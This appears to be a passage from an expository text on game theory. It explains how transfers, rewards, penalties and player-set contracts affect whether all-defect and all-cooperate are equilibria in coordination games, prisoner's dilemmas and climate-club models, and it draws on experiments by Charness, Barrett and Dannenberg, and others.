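All-defect is a strict equilibrium because a lone cooperator loses 5. All-cooperate is also strict because each player gets 3 and would get 0 by defecting. The critical mass is three others, so a player should cooperate only when expecting at least that many to cooperate.

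If a player thinks each of the others will cooperate with probability x, the expected gain from cooperating is 8x − 5, which is positive only if x is above 5/8. In the random-group model of Peña and colleagues, cooperation likewise spreads when the share of cooperators is above 5/8.

Several authors count a critical mass differently, so readers may need to check which definition a source uses. Schelling's k is the smallest number of players who are better off cooperating together than if everyone defected. In this project k is four, the player plus three others. But a prisoner's dilemma can also have a k, even though an individual always does better by defecting and there is no critical mass in the sense used here.

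Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, used a six-player game based on airline security. An airline can pay to screen its own luggage but may still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen, so screening is worth more when the other airlines do it too. In the game, protection cost 32 units of play money and removed a 40% risk of losing 100. Each unprotected player could also pass a loss on to the others. Their figures imply an expected gain from buying protection of −19, −16, −12, −7, 0 and 8 as the number of other buyers rises from zero to five. A player expects to lose by buying when nobody else does and to gain by buying when everybody else does, so nobody buying and everybody buying are both equilibria. Gong and colleagues put the tipping point at four other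 buyers, though at that number a player who cares only about expected money just breaks even.

### Searching from both ends

Counting cooperators is enough only if the players are interchangeable. If they differ, another method works, provided that nobody's gain from cooperating falls when someone else starts to cooperate. Games with this property are called *supermodular games*. The general definition allows more than two actions, ordered from low to high, and requires that a player's gain from raising their own action never falls when others raise theirs. If an action has several parts, raising one part must not reduce the gain from raising another.

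Milgrom and Roberts credit Topkis with showing in 1979 that a broad class of these games has a lowest and a highest pure equilibrium, and with giving a way to compute them. Their own proof extends the result and finds both equilibria by repeated best responses. With two actions, the search for the lowest goes as follows:

1. Start with everyone defecting.
2. Let every player who would gain by cooperating switch.
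3. Repeat the second step until nobody else wants to switch.

Nobody who has switched wants to switch back, because the number of cooperators only grows, so the search ends after at most n rounds. The players who switch in the first round would gain by cooperating whatever the others did, so they cooperate in every equilibrium. Given that, the players who switch in the second round do too, and so on, so the search ends at the lowest equilibrium. Starting with everyone cooperating and letting players drop out leads to the highest equilibrium in the same way. With 20 players, each search takes at most 20 rounds, while checking every outcome would mean checking more than a million.

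If both searches end at the same outcome, that outcome is the only equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts show that players could then also work it out by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. If the search from below never moves from its starting point, all-defect, then all-defect is an equilibrium.

An example from Schelling's paper on hockey helmets shows that the search from above can end at all-defect. Each person needs 100 watts to read by, has a 60-watt bulb, and gets half as much light from a neighbour's bulb as from their own. With their own lamp on, a person gets 120 watts if two neighbours' lamps are on and 90 if only one is. If people sit in a circle with every lamp on, nobody wants to switch off. If five people sit in a line, the two at the ends can't read, so they switch off. Their neighbours then can't read either, and after three rounds every lamp is off. All-off is an equilibrium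 in both arrangements, and the only one in the line.

Differences between players can also remove all-defect while leaving another poor equilibrium. Suppose each player in the five-player project still gets 2 for each other cooperator, but player 1 enjoys taking part and gains 1 even by joining alone. Players 2 to 5 have costs of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Once player 1 joins, player 2 gains 1 by joining, then player 3 does, and so on until everyone has joined. All-cooperate is the only equilibrium. But if player 3's cost is 5 instead of 3, the search from below stops after players 1 and 2 join. The search from above still stops at all-cooperate, so there are two equilibria again. A designer who tested only all-defect would miss the equilibrium with two cooperators.

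According to Vives and Vravosinos, if a change makes a higher action more attractive to every player whatever the others do, and the game is still supermodular, neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium can fall. Players who start at an equilibrium and keep adjusting to each other also end up cooperating at least as much as before. A fixed reward for cooperating is a change of this kind, so it can't backfire in this model, but it may be too small to move anyone away from all-defect.

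### Running transfers through the project

The next table adds different transfers to the original five-player project. The last column gives the number of cooperators in each pure equilibrium.

| Gain from cooperating when this many others do | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Equal sharing of the total | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 and 5 |
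| Bonus of 10 each if all five cooperate | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 13 | 0 and 5 |
| Reward of 2 for each cooperator | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 and 5 |
| Reward of 5.1 for a lone cooperator only | 0.1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 5 |
| Reward of 5.1 for each cooperator | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5 only |

Under equal sharing, each player receives a fifth of the group's total payoff, which is 0, −5, −6, −3, 4 and 15 for zero to five cooperators. A player who switches therefore gains a fifth of the change in the total. The critical mass falls from three other cooperators to two, because a third cooperator raises the total from −6 to −3. But the first cooperator lowers the total by 5 and so loses 1, which means all-defect is still a strict equilibrium.

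Sharing more doesn't solve this. In the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues study, a lone cooperator who keeps a share s of their own payoff loses 5s. The critical mass falls to two other cooperators if players keep less than half of their payoffs, and to one if they keep less than a seventh. But a lone cooperator can never gain, because nobody else earns anything from their effort that could be sent back. The project doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' condition that every switch to cooperation must raise the total payoff.

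The result that Vives and Vravosinos describe also doesn't cover equal sharing, which raises the gain from cooperating when few others cooperate but lowers it from 3 to 2.2 when all the others do. The lower gain does no harm here, though it means a player loses a little less by leaving all-cooperate.

The joint bonus changes only the last number. It makes all-cooperate, which was already an equilibrium, more attractive, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to go first or lower the critical mass. It does have some effect on a player who is unsure about the others, because all of them might cooperate. With a bonus of 10, such a player should cooperate if each of the others does so with a probability above about 53%, compared with 62.5% without the bonus. That is a small change for a scheme that would cost 50 if everyone cooperated.

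A fixed reward for each cooperator raises every number in the sequence by the same amount. The critical mass falls to two other cooperators if the reward is above 1, and to one if it is above 3. Above 5, it falls to zero and cooperating becomes dominant. But a reward of 5.1 each costs 25.5 if everyone joins, more than the 15 the project produces.

Promising 5.1 to a player who turns out to be the only cooperator, and nothing otherwise, looks inexpensive and removes all-defect. However, it also creates an equilibrium in which exactly one player cooperates and collects the reward, while the other four stay out because joining would lower each one's payoff by 3. In the random-group model, the population could settle with fewer than 1% of its members cooperating. The promise breaks the original game's strategic complementarity because the first player's cooperation now makes cooperating less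 attractive to the second. After adding a transfer, a designer should therefore recalculate the whole sequence and find every point where it changes sign.

### How firm the bad equilibrium is

If all-defect survives, it may still be fragile. The easiest check is whether it is strict. A player who leaves all-defect loses 5 without transfers and 1 under equal sharing. The equilibrium is therefore strict in both cases, but under equal sharing a player who deviates by mistake or as an experiment loses much less.

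Another test removes weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It never removes a strict equilibrium, because each player's action there is the only best response to the others' actions. The test can matter only when a lone cooperator exactly breaks even, and even then it doesn't always remove all-defect. If every cooperator receives exactly 5, the gains from cooperating are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Defecting is weakly dominated, so the test removes all-defect. If only a lone cooperator receives 5, the gains are 0, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Defecting is sometimes better, so all-defect survives. The rule about the first non-zero value in the sequence gives the same answers.

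The test doesn't require communication, but it assumes that players are cautious enough to avoid an action that might hurt them, even if they are almost certain that it won't. When players repeat the elimination over several rounds, each must also trust the others to be equally cautious. The order of elimination can change the result in some games, though Vives and Vravosinos cite work by Sobel on when it doesn't matter in games much like these. Avramopoulos considers how players might instead leave an equilibrium that isn't strict by drifting to another action because it does them no harm. If every cooperator receives 5, one player who drifts into cooperating gives all the others a reason to cooperate too.

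Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, define an equilibrium's resilience as the number of players who can depart from it before anyone else has a reason to follow. In the five-player project, all-defect has a resilience of two, because a third cooperator would make cooperating worthwhile for the rest. All-cooperate has a resilience of one, because if two players defect, the other three lose 1 each. Equal sharing lowers the resilience of all-defect to one and raises that of all-cooperate to two. A designer who checked only whether all-defect was still an equilibrium would miss this benefit.

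One of their examples shows how much resilience depends on the payoff to those who move first. Each of 100,000 citizens can rebel or stay quiet, and staying quiet is worth 0. The government jails one random rebel for a day. The jailed rebel gets −1 and every other rebel gets 2. A lone rebel is certain to be jailed, so everyone staying quiet is an equilibrium, but rebelling becomes worthwhile once two people do it. If the government instead jails up to 100 rebels for a year, at a payoff of −365 each, at least 18,350 people must rebel before rebelling is as good on average as staying quiet. Universal quiet and universal rebellion are equilibria in both versions, so the basic equilibrium test doesn't distinguish between them.

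The tests so far apply to players who act separately. Aumann introduced the concept of a *strong equilibrium* in 1959. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs. All-defect in the five-player project is not strong, because four players who switch to cooperating together get 1 each, and five get 3 each. Three would lose 1 each, so the group needs at least four members.

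By this standard, all-defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma isn't a strong equilibrium either, because both players would gain if both cooperated. But each would then want to defect. A strong equilibrium must withstand even agreements that nobody would keep, so requiring one makes sense only if groups can bind their members or trust them to keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

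Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, assume instead that players can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. A group's agreement to leave an equilibrium then matters only if the members would want to carry it out. It fails if some smaller group among them would want to break away under an agreement that would itself hold. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group has an agreement that would hold and would benefit all its members.

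All-defect is coalition-proof in a two-player prisoner's dilemma because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. It is not coalition-proof in the five-player project or in a stag hunt, where no player or smaller group gains by leaving once everyone has agreed to cooperate.

Milgrom and Roberts show more generally, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, that if a game has strategic complementarities and each player benefits when others take higher actions, only the highest equilibrium withstands every group agreement that its members would have an incentive to keep. So if all-cooperate is an equilibrium of such a game, all-defect fails this test.

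This reassurance is limited, because at least four of the five players must be able to talk to each other, and each must believe that the others will cooperate. If exactly four agree to cooperate and one of them defects, the other three lose 1 each. Among people who can't talk, or who don't believe what they hear, all-defect is as stable as before. The joint bonus is more useful to a group that can talk, because with it each member gains 13 instead of 3 when they switch to cooperating together.

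A good equilibrium can pass the group tests and still be vulnerable to mistakes. Kalai and Kalai describe a chip producer who prefers to make one type of chip and many users who each want to match the producer's choice. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses the producer's preferred type, and this equilibrium is both strong and coalition-proof. Yet if an unforeseen event makes the producer choose the other type, every user is left with the wrong chip. Designers who want all-cooperate to last should also check its resilience to such mistakes.

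### Linking trade to a global public good

Governments have considered making access to trade depend on cooperation over climate change. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from everyone else. In his simulations, all, some or no countries joined, depending on the tax and the tariff. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) built a simpler model to identify the games underlying these results.

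In their model, identical countries trade in pairs. Joining the agreement means supplying the public good, trading freely with other members and imposing tariffs on non-members. The outcome depends on three amounts:

- the *net cost* of supplying the good, after subtracting the supplier's own benefit from it;
- the *tariff gain*, which is what a sole member gains by putting tariffs on all the other countries;
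- the *avoided harm*, which is what a country saves by joining when all the others are members and would otherwise put tariffs on it.

If non-members can't retaliate, g(0) is the tariff gain minus the net cost, and the gain from joining when everyone else has joined is the avoided harm minus the net cost. The signs of these two numbers determine which type of game it is.

| | Net cost above the avoided harm | Net cost below the avoided harm |
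|---|---|---|
| Net cost above the tariff gain | prisoner's dilemma, no members | two equilibria, no members or all |
| Net cost below the tariff gain | some countries join and others don't | full cooperation only |

Barrett and Dannenberg point out that when Nordhaus's simulation ends with every country in the club, we can't tell whether full membership was the only equilibrium or one of two. His algorithm reports only the equilibrium it reaches.

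His analysis also relies on all countries agreeing beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this promise isn't credible, because a country that faces a tariff does best to impose one in return. If non-members retaliate, the first country to join pays for the public good and starts a trade war with everyone else. Then g(0) is always negative, so an empty agreement is an equilibrium. The game is either a prisoner's dilemma or has two equilibria, and if it has two, the critical mass is always more than half of the other countries.

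Suppose, for example, that there are five countries and the net cost of supplying the good is 3. A country's payoff from trade with each partner is 3 if neither imposes a tariff, 4 if only it does, −1 if only the partner does, and 0 if both do. Without retaliation, a country's gains from joining when zero, one, two, three or four others have joined are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, so full membership is the only equilibrium. With retaliation, the gains are −15, −9, −3, 3 and 9, so the first country gains from joining only if the others don't retaliate.

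Barrett and Dannenberg tested the version with retaliation on students in groups of five, without mentioning trade or climate. In the "High" treatment, the gains from cooperating ranged from −15 to 9, as in the example, and the critical mass was three others. In the "Low" treatment, trade was worth less, the gains were −7, −5, −3, −1 and 1, and the critical mass was four others. Groups first played the unlinked game, a prisoner's dilemma, for five rounds. They then voted four times on whether to link, playing five rounds after each vote.

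When a single vote was enough to link and nobody had to cooperate afterwards, 19 of the 20 High groups tried linking and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. All 20 Low groups tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Moving from all-defect to all-cooperate was worth 5 per player in both treatments, but a lone cooperator lost more than twice as much in High as in Low. So g(0) was a poor guide to which groups would escape all-defect, and the critical mass was a better one. This is only one comparison, and the treatments also differed in their other payoffs. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed either failed again or gave up linking.

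Other groups voted on something closer to a treaty. Linking required three votes in High or four in Low, and if it passed, those who had voted for it had to cooperate. In theory, signing such a treaty is weakly dominant, because signatories owe nothing if too few countries sign, and the rest will want to cooperate as well if enough do. Nobody signing can still be an equilibrium, but eliminating weakly dominated actions rules it out.

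The students took some time to behave this way. Only 50% of High groups and 40% of Low groups linked at the first vote, but 95% and 75% did at the last. Almost everyone cooperated once their group had linked. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that some players had naive expectations. Someone who assumes that the others will choose at random in either game expects to earn more by voting against linking and then defecting. In a questionnaire after the experiment, players who had never played the linked game reported similar expectations about cooperation in both games, whereas those who had played it expected the two to differ. Their experience may therefore have shaped their beliefs, rather than their beliefs shaping how they played.

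## When the players set the transfers themselves

So far we have treated the size of each transfer as given, but in many schemes the players choose it. Each player wants to pay little and receive a lot, which affects how large the transfers become and whether all-defect remains an equilibrium.

### Paying each other to cooperate

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed a two-stage procedure, the *compensation mechanism*.

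1. Each player makes a binding offer to pay the other a fixed amount if the other cooperates. They make these offers at the same time.
2. Both players see the offers and then play the game.

Each player offers to reward the other for cooperating, so no regulator has to set the amounts. The mechanism formalizes an argument that Ronald Coase made in 1960. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and the damage exceeds the rancher's benefit from letting the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep them in, even if the law allows roaming. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma is in both positions, since each gains by defecting and is harmed when the other defects.

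Generous offers tend not to last. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) gives an example in which offers of 10 from each side make cooperating dominant for both players. Player 2's greed is only 2 and player 2's fear is 4, so player 1 could cut the offer to 5 and player 2 would still cooperate whatever player 1 did.

### How large the offers can be

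Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, works out which pairs of offers can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players cooperate. In the terms used here, there are four conditions:

- Each offer is at least the recipient's greed, or the recipient would defect against a cooperator.
- Each offer is at most the payer's own R − S. Above that, the payer would rather cooperate alone than pay for the other's cooperation.
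- What a player pays minus what they receive is at most their own R − P, or they would prefer all-defect.
- Neither offer exceeds the recipient's greed or fear, whichever is larger. Anything above that is more than the recipient needs in order to cooperate regardless, so the payer would trim it.

Some prisoner's dilemmas have no suitable offers. For such offers to exist, all-cooperate must give a total payoff at least as high as when only one player cooperates, and greed must not exceed fear for one player while fear exceeds greed for the other. For the second condition, Qin relies on Ziss, who showed in a 1997 comment on Varian's paper that the mechanism can't lead to all-cooperate for some payoffs.

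If greed exceeds fear for both players, each offer must equal the recipient's greed. In Fligler's two-player example, all-cooperate is worth 7 to player 1 and 5 to player 2 before transfers. Player 1 must offer 4 and player 2 must offer 2, so player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 7. Both still do better than the 3 and 2 they get from all-defect.

If fear exceeds greed for both players, each offer must lie between the recipient's greed and fear, the range in which all-cooperate and all-defect are both equilibria. So players who set the rewards themselves have a reason to offer less than would remove the all-defect equilibrium.

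Game 1 in the experiment by Charness and colleagues is an example. Player 1 has a greed of 12 and a fear of 20, and player 2 has a greed of 8 and a fear of 16. Player 1 can therefore offer anything from 8 to 16, and player 2 anything from 12 to 20. The second and third conditions make no difference here.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) when | No offers | Player 1 offers 12, player 2 offers 16 |
|---|---|---|
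| both cooperate | 40, 52 | 44, 48 |
| only player 1 cooperates | 8, 60 | 24, 44 |
| only player 2 cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 20 |
| neither cooperates | 28, 24 | 28, 24 |

With these offers in place, a player who deviates alone from either all-cooperate or all-defect loses 4, so both are strict equilibria of the second stage.

Player 1 would rather offer 11 than 12, but player 2 can deter this by planning to defect after any offer below 12. The plan is credible because all-defect is an equilibrium of the second stage, so neither player would want to depart from it alone. The all-defect equilibrium therefore keeps offers from falling to the minimum, even when nobody plays it.

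### Why looking ahead can rule out all-defect

All-defect is an equilibrium once the offers have been made, but it may not be part of an equilibrium of the whole two-stage game. Suppose that in Game 1 the players make suitable offers and then both defect, so that player 2 gets 24. Player 2 could have offered 21 instead. That is more than both player 1's fear and player 1's greed, so player 1 would have cooperated whatever player 2 did. Player 2 could then have defected and kept 60 − 21 = 39. This is more than 24, so the original plan was not an equilibrium.

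In general, a player can upset all-defect this way if T − P, the gain from defecting against a cooperator instead of a defector, is larger than the cost of making cooperation dominant for the other player. In these three games, that cost is slightly more than the other player's fear.

| Player 1, player 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 12, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Fear | 20, 16 | 16, 16 | 24, 28 |
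| T − P | 24, 36 | 20, 36 | 20, 16 |

In Games 1 and 2, either player can profit by paying the other to cooperate while defecting. In Game 3, player 1 would have to pay more than 28 to gain 20, and player 2 would have to pay more than 24 to gain 16. A player who makes such a large offer can profit only by also cooperating and collecting the other player's offer. For example, if player 1 offers 29 and both cooperate, player 1 gets 44 − 29 plus player 2's offer. The total is 27 if player 2 offers 12 and 33 if player 2 offers 18, compared with 32 from all-defect. Charness and colleagues show that looking ahead rules out all-defect in Game 3 only if at least one of the two offers is above 16.

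I don't expect many people to reason like this. A player has to think of an offer that nobody made, work out how the other player would have responded to it, and conclude from its absence that the other player must be planning to cooperate. By the time the players choose their actions, it is too late to make the better offer. A player who suspects the other hasn't followed the argument still does best by defecting. Charness and colleagues also doubted that people in a laboratory would reason this far.

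### What players did in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions with 16 people each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They selected students with high grades or majors in mathematics or science, to improve the chance of seeing the offers the theory predicts. Each person played 25 periods, with a randomly drawn partner and role each time. For each game, two sessions allowed offers and one did not.

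| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without offers | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with offers | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Both cooperated, after offers that met Qin's conditions | 54% | 60% | 29% |

Cooperation rose roughly fourfold in each game, a large effect for such a simple procedure. But if everyone had looked ahead, the last row would show 100% for Games 1 and 2. Even these students, when given suitable offers, failed to reach all-cooperate at least 40% of the time.

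Several features of the offers affected cooperation, including whether they exceeded the minimum needed to sustain all-cooperate. If both players offer exactly that minimum in Game 1, which is 12, player 1 gets 40 from either action when player 2 cooperates. When player 2 defects, player 1 gets 20 from cooperating and 28 from defecting, so player 1 can lose by cooperating but never gains. Player 1 may also resent the offer, because player 2 gains 32 from player 1's cooperation and shares none of it. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher after such borderline offers than after offers too small to sustain all-cooperate. It was another 18 to 38 points higher when both offers exceeded the recipient's greed. Among offers that met Qin's conditions, a borderline offer reduced the chance that both players cooperated by 32 points.

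Larger offers also helped, with each extra cent in the combined offers raising the chance that both players cooperated by about 2.6 percentage points. Players responded to what they stood to receive, although in theory the size of an offer shouldn't matter once it is large enough to sustain all-cooperate. The amount they had promised to pay had no significant effect, as one would expect, since their own choice didn't change whether they owed it.

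The most surprising result is that players cooperated most often after equal offers, which cancel out if both cooperate. After suitable offers in Game 1, both cooperated 77% of the time if the offers were equal, 52% if the offers brought the two players' payoffs from all-cooperate closer together, and 40% if they pushed them further apart. The order was the same in the other two games, though the differences were smaller. If players mainly disliked inequality, offers that narrowed the gap should have worked best. Perhaps players saw equal offers as the obvious deal. In Game 2, players offered each other exactly 9, one more than the other's greed, 27 times, and both cooperated in 23 of those cases.

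I treat these patterns as suggestive because the players chose the offers themselves. People who make equal or generous offers may be people who would have cooperated anyway. An experiment that assigned offers at random would separate the effect of the offers from the players' existing tendency to cooperate.

It is also unclear whether anyone used the look-ahead argument. Cooperation was lowest in Game 3, where the argument often fails, and in more than three quarters of that game's suitable pairs of offers, neither offer was above 16. But Game 3 also had the largest fear and the smallest gain from moving from all-defect to all-cooperate (20 for the pair, against 40 in the other games). Either difference could explain the lower cooperation.

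### When suitable offers make cooperating dominant

James Andreoni and Varian had tested the mechanism in 1999 on a game where all-defect should have been less of a problem. One player had T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and the other had T = 11, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0. Greed equals fear for each player, so Qin's conditions allow only one pair of offers, 4 from the first player and 3 from the second. With these offers, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other does. If offers must be whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 are also part of an equilibrium, and they make cooperating dominant.

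According to Charness and colleagues, the mechanism raised cooperation in that game from 26% to 50%. A later paper, *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004), reports this rise as being from one third to two thirds. The 50% is close to the rates in the three coordination games, although one would expect more cooperation when suitable offers remove all-defect than when they leave it in place. The comparison is loose, because the students and payoffs differed and the overall rates include pairs whose offers were too small.

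The size of the offers may have mattered. In Andreoni and Varian's game, the players had to promise each other a total of 9, more than the 7 they would get together from all-defect. In Game 1, the offers need to total only 22 to make each player strictly prefer to cooperate if the other does, which is less than the 52 the pair would get from all-defect.

Bracht and colleagues compared the compensation mechanism with a scheme in which the designer sets the payments. Each player in a pair had 50 points to keep or contribute to a public good. Without transfers, the equilibrium contribution was 10 each. Under the compensation mechanism, theory predicts that each player will offer to cover half of the other's contribution and that each will then contribute 20. Under the designer's scheme, players paid a tax or received a subsidy that depended on how much more or less they contributed than their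 partner. Both schemes raised contributions, but the theory predicted the average contribution more reliably under the tax and subsidy.

*Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010) studies a simpler setting in which only one side needs an incentive. The person who would later divide the money could offer to pay an investor for cooperating. When the efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached it two thirds of the time. Bracht also found signs that fairness concerns and a loss of people's own motivation to cooperate interfered with the incentives.

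### Promising to compensate a lone cooperator

Rewards are expensive because the players have to pay them when both cooperate. Qin also studies penalties, which each player promises to pay the other if they defect while the other cooperates. Nobody pays a penalty when both cooperate, so neither player can save money by promising a smaller one.

If each player's fear is at least as large as the other's greed, the penalty a player promises for defecting can be anything from that player's own greed to the other player's R − S. In Game 1, player 1 can promise between 12 and 44, and player 2 between 8 and 32. Since R − S is always larger than fear, suitable penalties can be large enough to remove all-defect.

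| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) when | No promises | Both promise 24 |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |
| only player 1 cooperates | 8, 60 | 32, 36 |
| only player 2 cooperates | 52, 8 | 28, 32 |
| neither cooperates | 28, 24 | 28, 24 |

A lone cooperator now gets 32, which is more than either player gets from all-defect, and cooperating is dominant for both. The promises are also part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so neither player would gain by changing them. Smaller penalties, such as 12 and 8, are part of an equilibrium too, but with them all-defect remains an equilibrium. A mediator could help by suggesting the larger penalties.

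Both limits have counterparts in contract law. A penalty at the lower limit takes away what the defector gained by breaking the agreement, while one at the upper limit puts the victim where they would have been if the other party had kept it. Common-law courts won't enforce agreed damages that appear to exceed the actual harm, but penalties up to the upper limit don't exceed it.

The result changes if players must pay whenever they defect, even if the other player defects too. Qin shows that each penalty can then be no larger than the defector's own fear, and all-defect always remains an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 promises 24 in Game 1. Player 1 would then rather cooperate alone, for 8, than join player 2 in defecting, for 4 before any penalty from player 2. Player 2 can therefore promise nothing, defect, and collect 60 instead of 52. So players avoid promising enough to make themselves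 willing to cooperate alone, which is what removing all-defect would require.

### When players can promise anything

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, allow a much wider range of promises. A player can offer any non-negative payment for any combination of actions, including their own. Their main finding is that this freedom can leave only inefficient equilibria, even though contracts are free and binding and everyone knows all the payoffs.

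Their example is a two-person public good. Contributing costs 5, and the first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second another 3. This gives the prisoner's dilemma in the first column of the table, in which greed is 2 and fear is 1. If each player offers the other 2 for contributing, as in the compensation mechanism, all-cooperate becomes an equilibrium.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) when | No payments | Each offers 2 for the other's contribution | Player 1 instead offers 1.1 for every contribution, including their own |
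|---|---|---|---|
| both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| only player 1 contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| only player 2 contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

But player 1 can do better, as the last column shows, by instead promising player 2 a payment of 1.1 for each contribution, whoever makes it. Player 1 would then owe 1.1 for contributing, which reduces the net value of player 2's reward from 2 to 0.9. That is too little to make contributing worthwhile, so the promise credibly commits player 1 not to contribute. Player 2 expects this but still contributes, because 1.1 just covers the loss from contributing alone. In the only equilibrium, player 2 contributes alone and player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2.

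Player 2 can do the same. To work out when such promises prevent cooperation, Jackson and Wilkie calculate each player's *solo payoff*, the most a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. With two players, each gets at least this much in equilibrium, because each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same payments back and then add promises of their own. In the public-good game the solo payoff is 3, which a player approaches by paying the other slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the players can earn at most 4 between them. So they can't settle on all-cooperate, and in every equilibrium players randomise over which promises to make.

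Other prisoner's dilemmas pass this test. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the solo payoff is again 3, but all-cooperate now gives each player 3, and Jackson and Wilkie show that an equilibrium can support it. Each player ranks the outcomes the same way in both games, so a designer has to know the payoff amounts.

Letting players freely promise each other transfers can even destroy a good equilibrium of the original game. In one example with three actions each, the players can match on an outcome worth 2 to each, on one worth 3 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, or on one with those payoffs reversed. Every other combination of actions gives both players nothing. The first outcome is an equilibrium and has the highest total payoff. But each player could use promises to steer play towards the outcome that gives them 3, and no equilibrium of the original game survives.

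Transfers that players set themselves work better in two-player stag hunts. In the version of the ditch game where half a ditch drains nothing, digging together is worth 3 each, staying home is worth 2, and digging alone is worth 0. Either neighbour can promise to pay the other 2.1 for digging alone. Digging is then dominant for the neighbour who receives the promise, so the one who made it will want to dig too, and neither has to pay. The solo payoff is therefore 3 for each neighbour. All-cooperate survives Jackson and Wilkie's test, but all-defect fails because it gives each neighbour only 2. As in the look-ahead argument, at least one player must see the opportunity and take it.

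The same kind of promise can harm people outside the game. Two firms that compete on price can each promise to pay half the monopoly profit to the other if they undercut its price. Jackson and Wilkie show that these promises let the firms keep the monopoly price in equilibrium. Charness and colleagues warn that the law should not enforce side contracts when cooperation means collusion.

### Three or more players

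Jackson and Wilkie find almost the opposite for games with at least three players, where every pure equilibrium of the original game survives. Any outcome that is at least as good for every player as one of those equilibria can also become an equilibrium. All-cooperate and all-defect can therefore both be equilibria when a group faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

The number of players matters because it affects how easily one player can cancel another's promise. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if the promiser defects. If there is only one other player, that player can promise to hand M back at no net cost. If there are two others, one of them would have to hand back 2M after receiving only M, which is too expensive, so the promise remains effective. Everyone can therefore commit to cooperating, but they can also commit to defecting in the same way.

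In the equilibrium that Jackson and Wilkie construct to preserve all-defect, each player promises the others large payments for *cooperating*. A real group seems unlikely to sign such contracts. A more realistic lesson is that in larger groups, we can't predict from theory alone which contracts people will write, and the coordination problem may move from the actions to the contracts.

Two players can get the benefit of a third by having someone with no stake in the game hold their deposits. An equilibrium can then support all-cooperate if it has the highest total payoff and is at least as good for both players as all-defect. However, the results for larger groups assume that players change their promises one at a time. If all but one of the players can act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and Jackson and Wilkie expect the problems of the two-player case to return.

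### Restricting contracts and asking for consent

One response is to restrict what players can promise. Varian's mechanism allows payments only for the *other* player's cooperation, which prevents the manoeuvre in the public-good example. The law might impose a similar restriction, since courts don't always enforce a promise when the other side has done nothing in return. But Jackson and Wilkie point out that players could get around this by making the payment depend very slightly on what the other side does.

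A second response is to require agreement. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, each player makes promises alone, and they suggest that players might do better with a joint contract that rules out any others. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) model the negotiation of contracts directly. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient, whether or not participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations every such equilibrium is inefficient. So adding players makes cooperation harder to support here, but easier in Jackson and Wilkie's model. A designer who relies on negotiation in a large group should consider what happens to people who don't take part.

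Other work also suggests that the outcome depends on how the players negotiate. Li and Schweinzer, in *Efficiency in strategic form games*, cite a result by Yamada that efficiency requires the players' offers to depend on each other. They also cite a model by Goranko and Turrini in which players can make, reject and withdraw offers over time, but efficiency still fails under certain conditions.

Li and Schweinzer propose that a randomly chosen player suggest a rule for dividing the total payoff, which applies only if everyone accepts it. This can make the efficient outcome an equilibrium in any symmetric game, but all-defect can remain an equilibrium even when everyone accepts the rule. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 1. Under an equal split, each player gets 3.5 when one cooperates and the other defects, so all-cooperate (5 each) and all-defect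 (4 each) are both strict equilibria.

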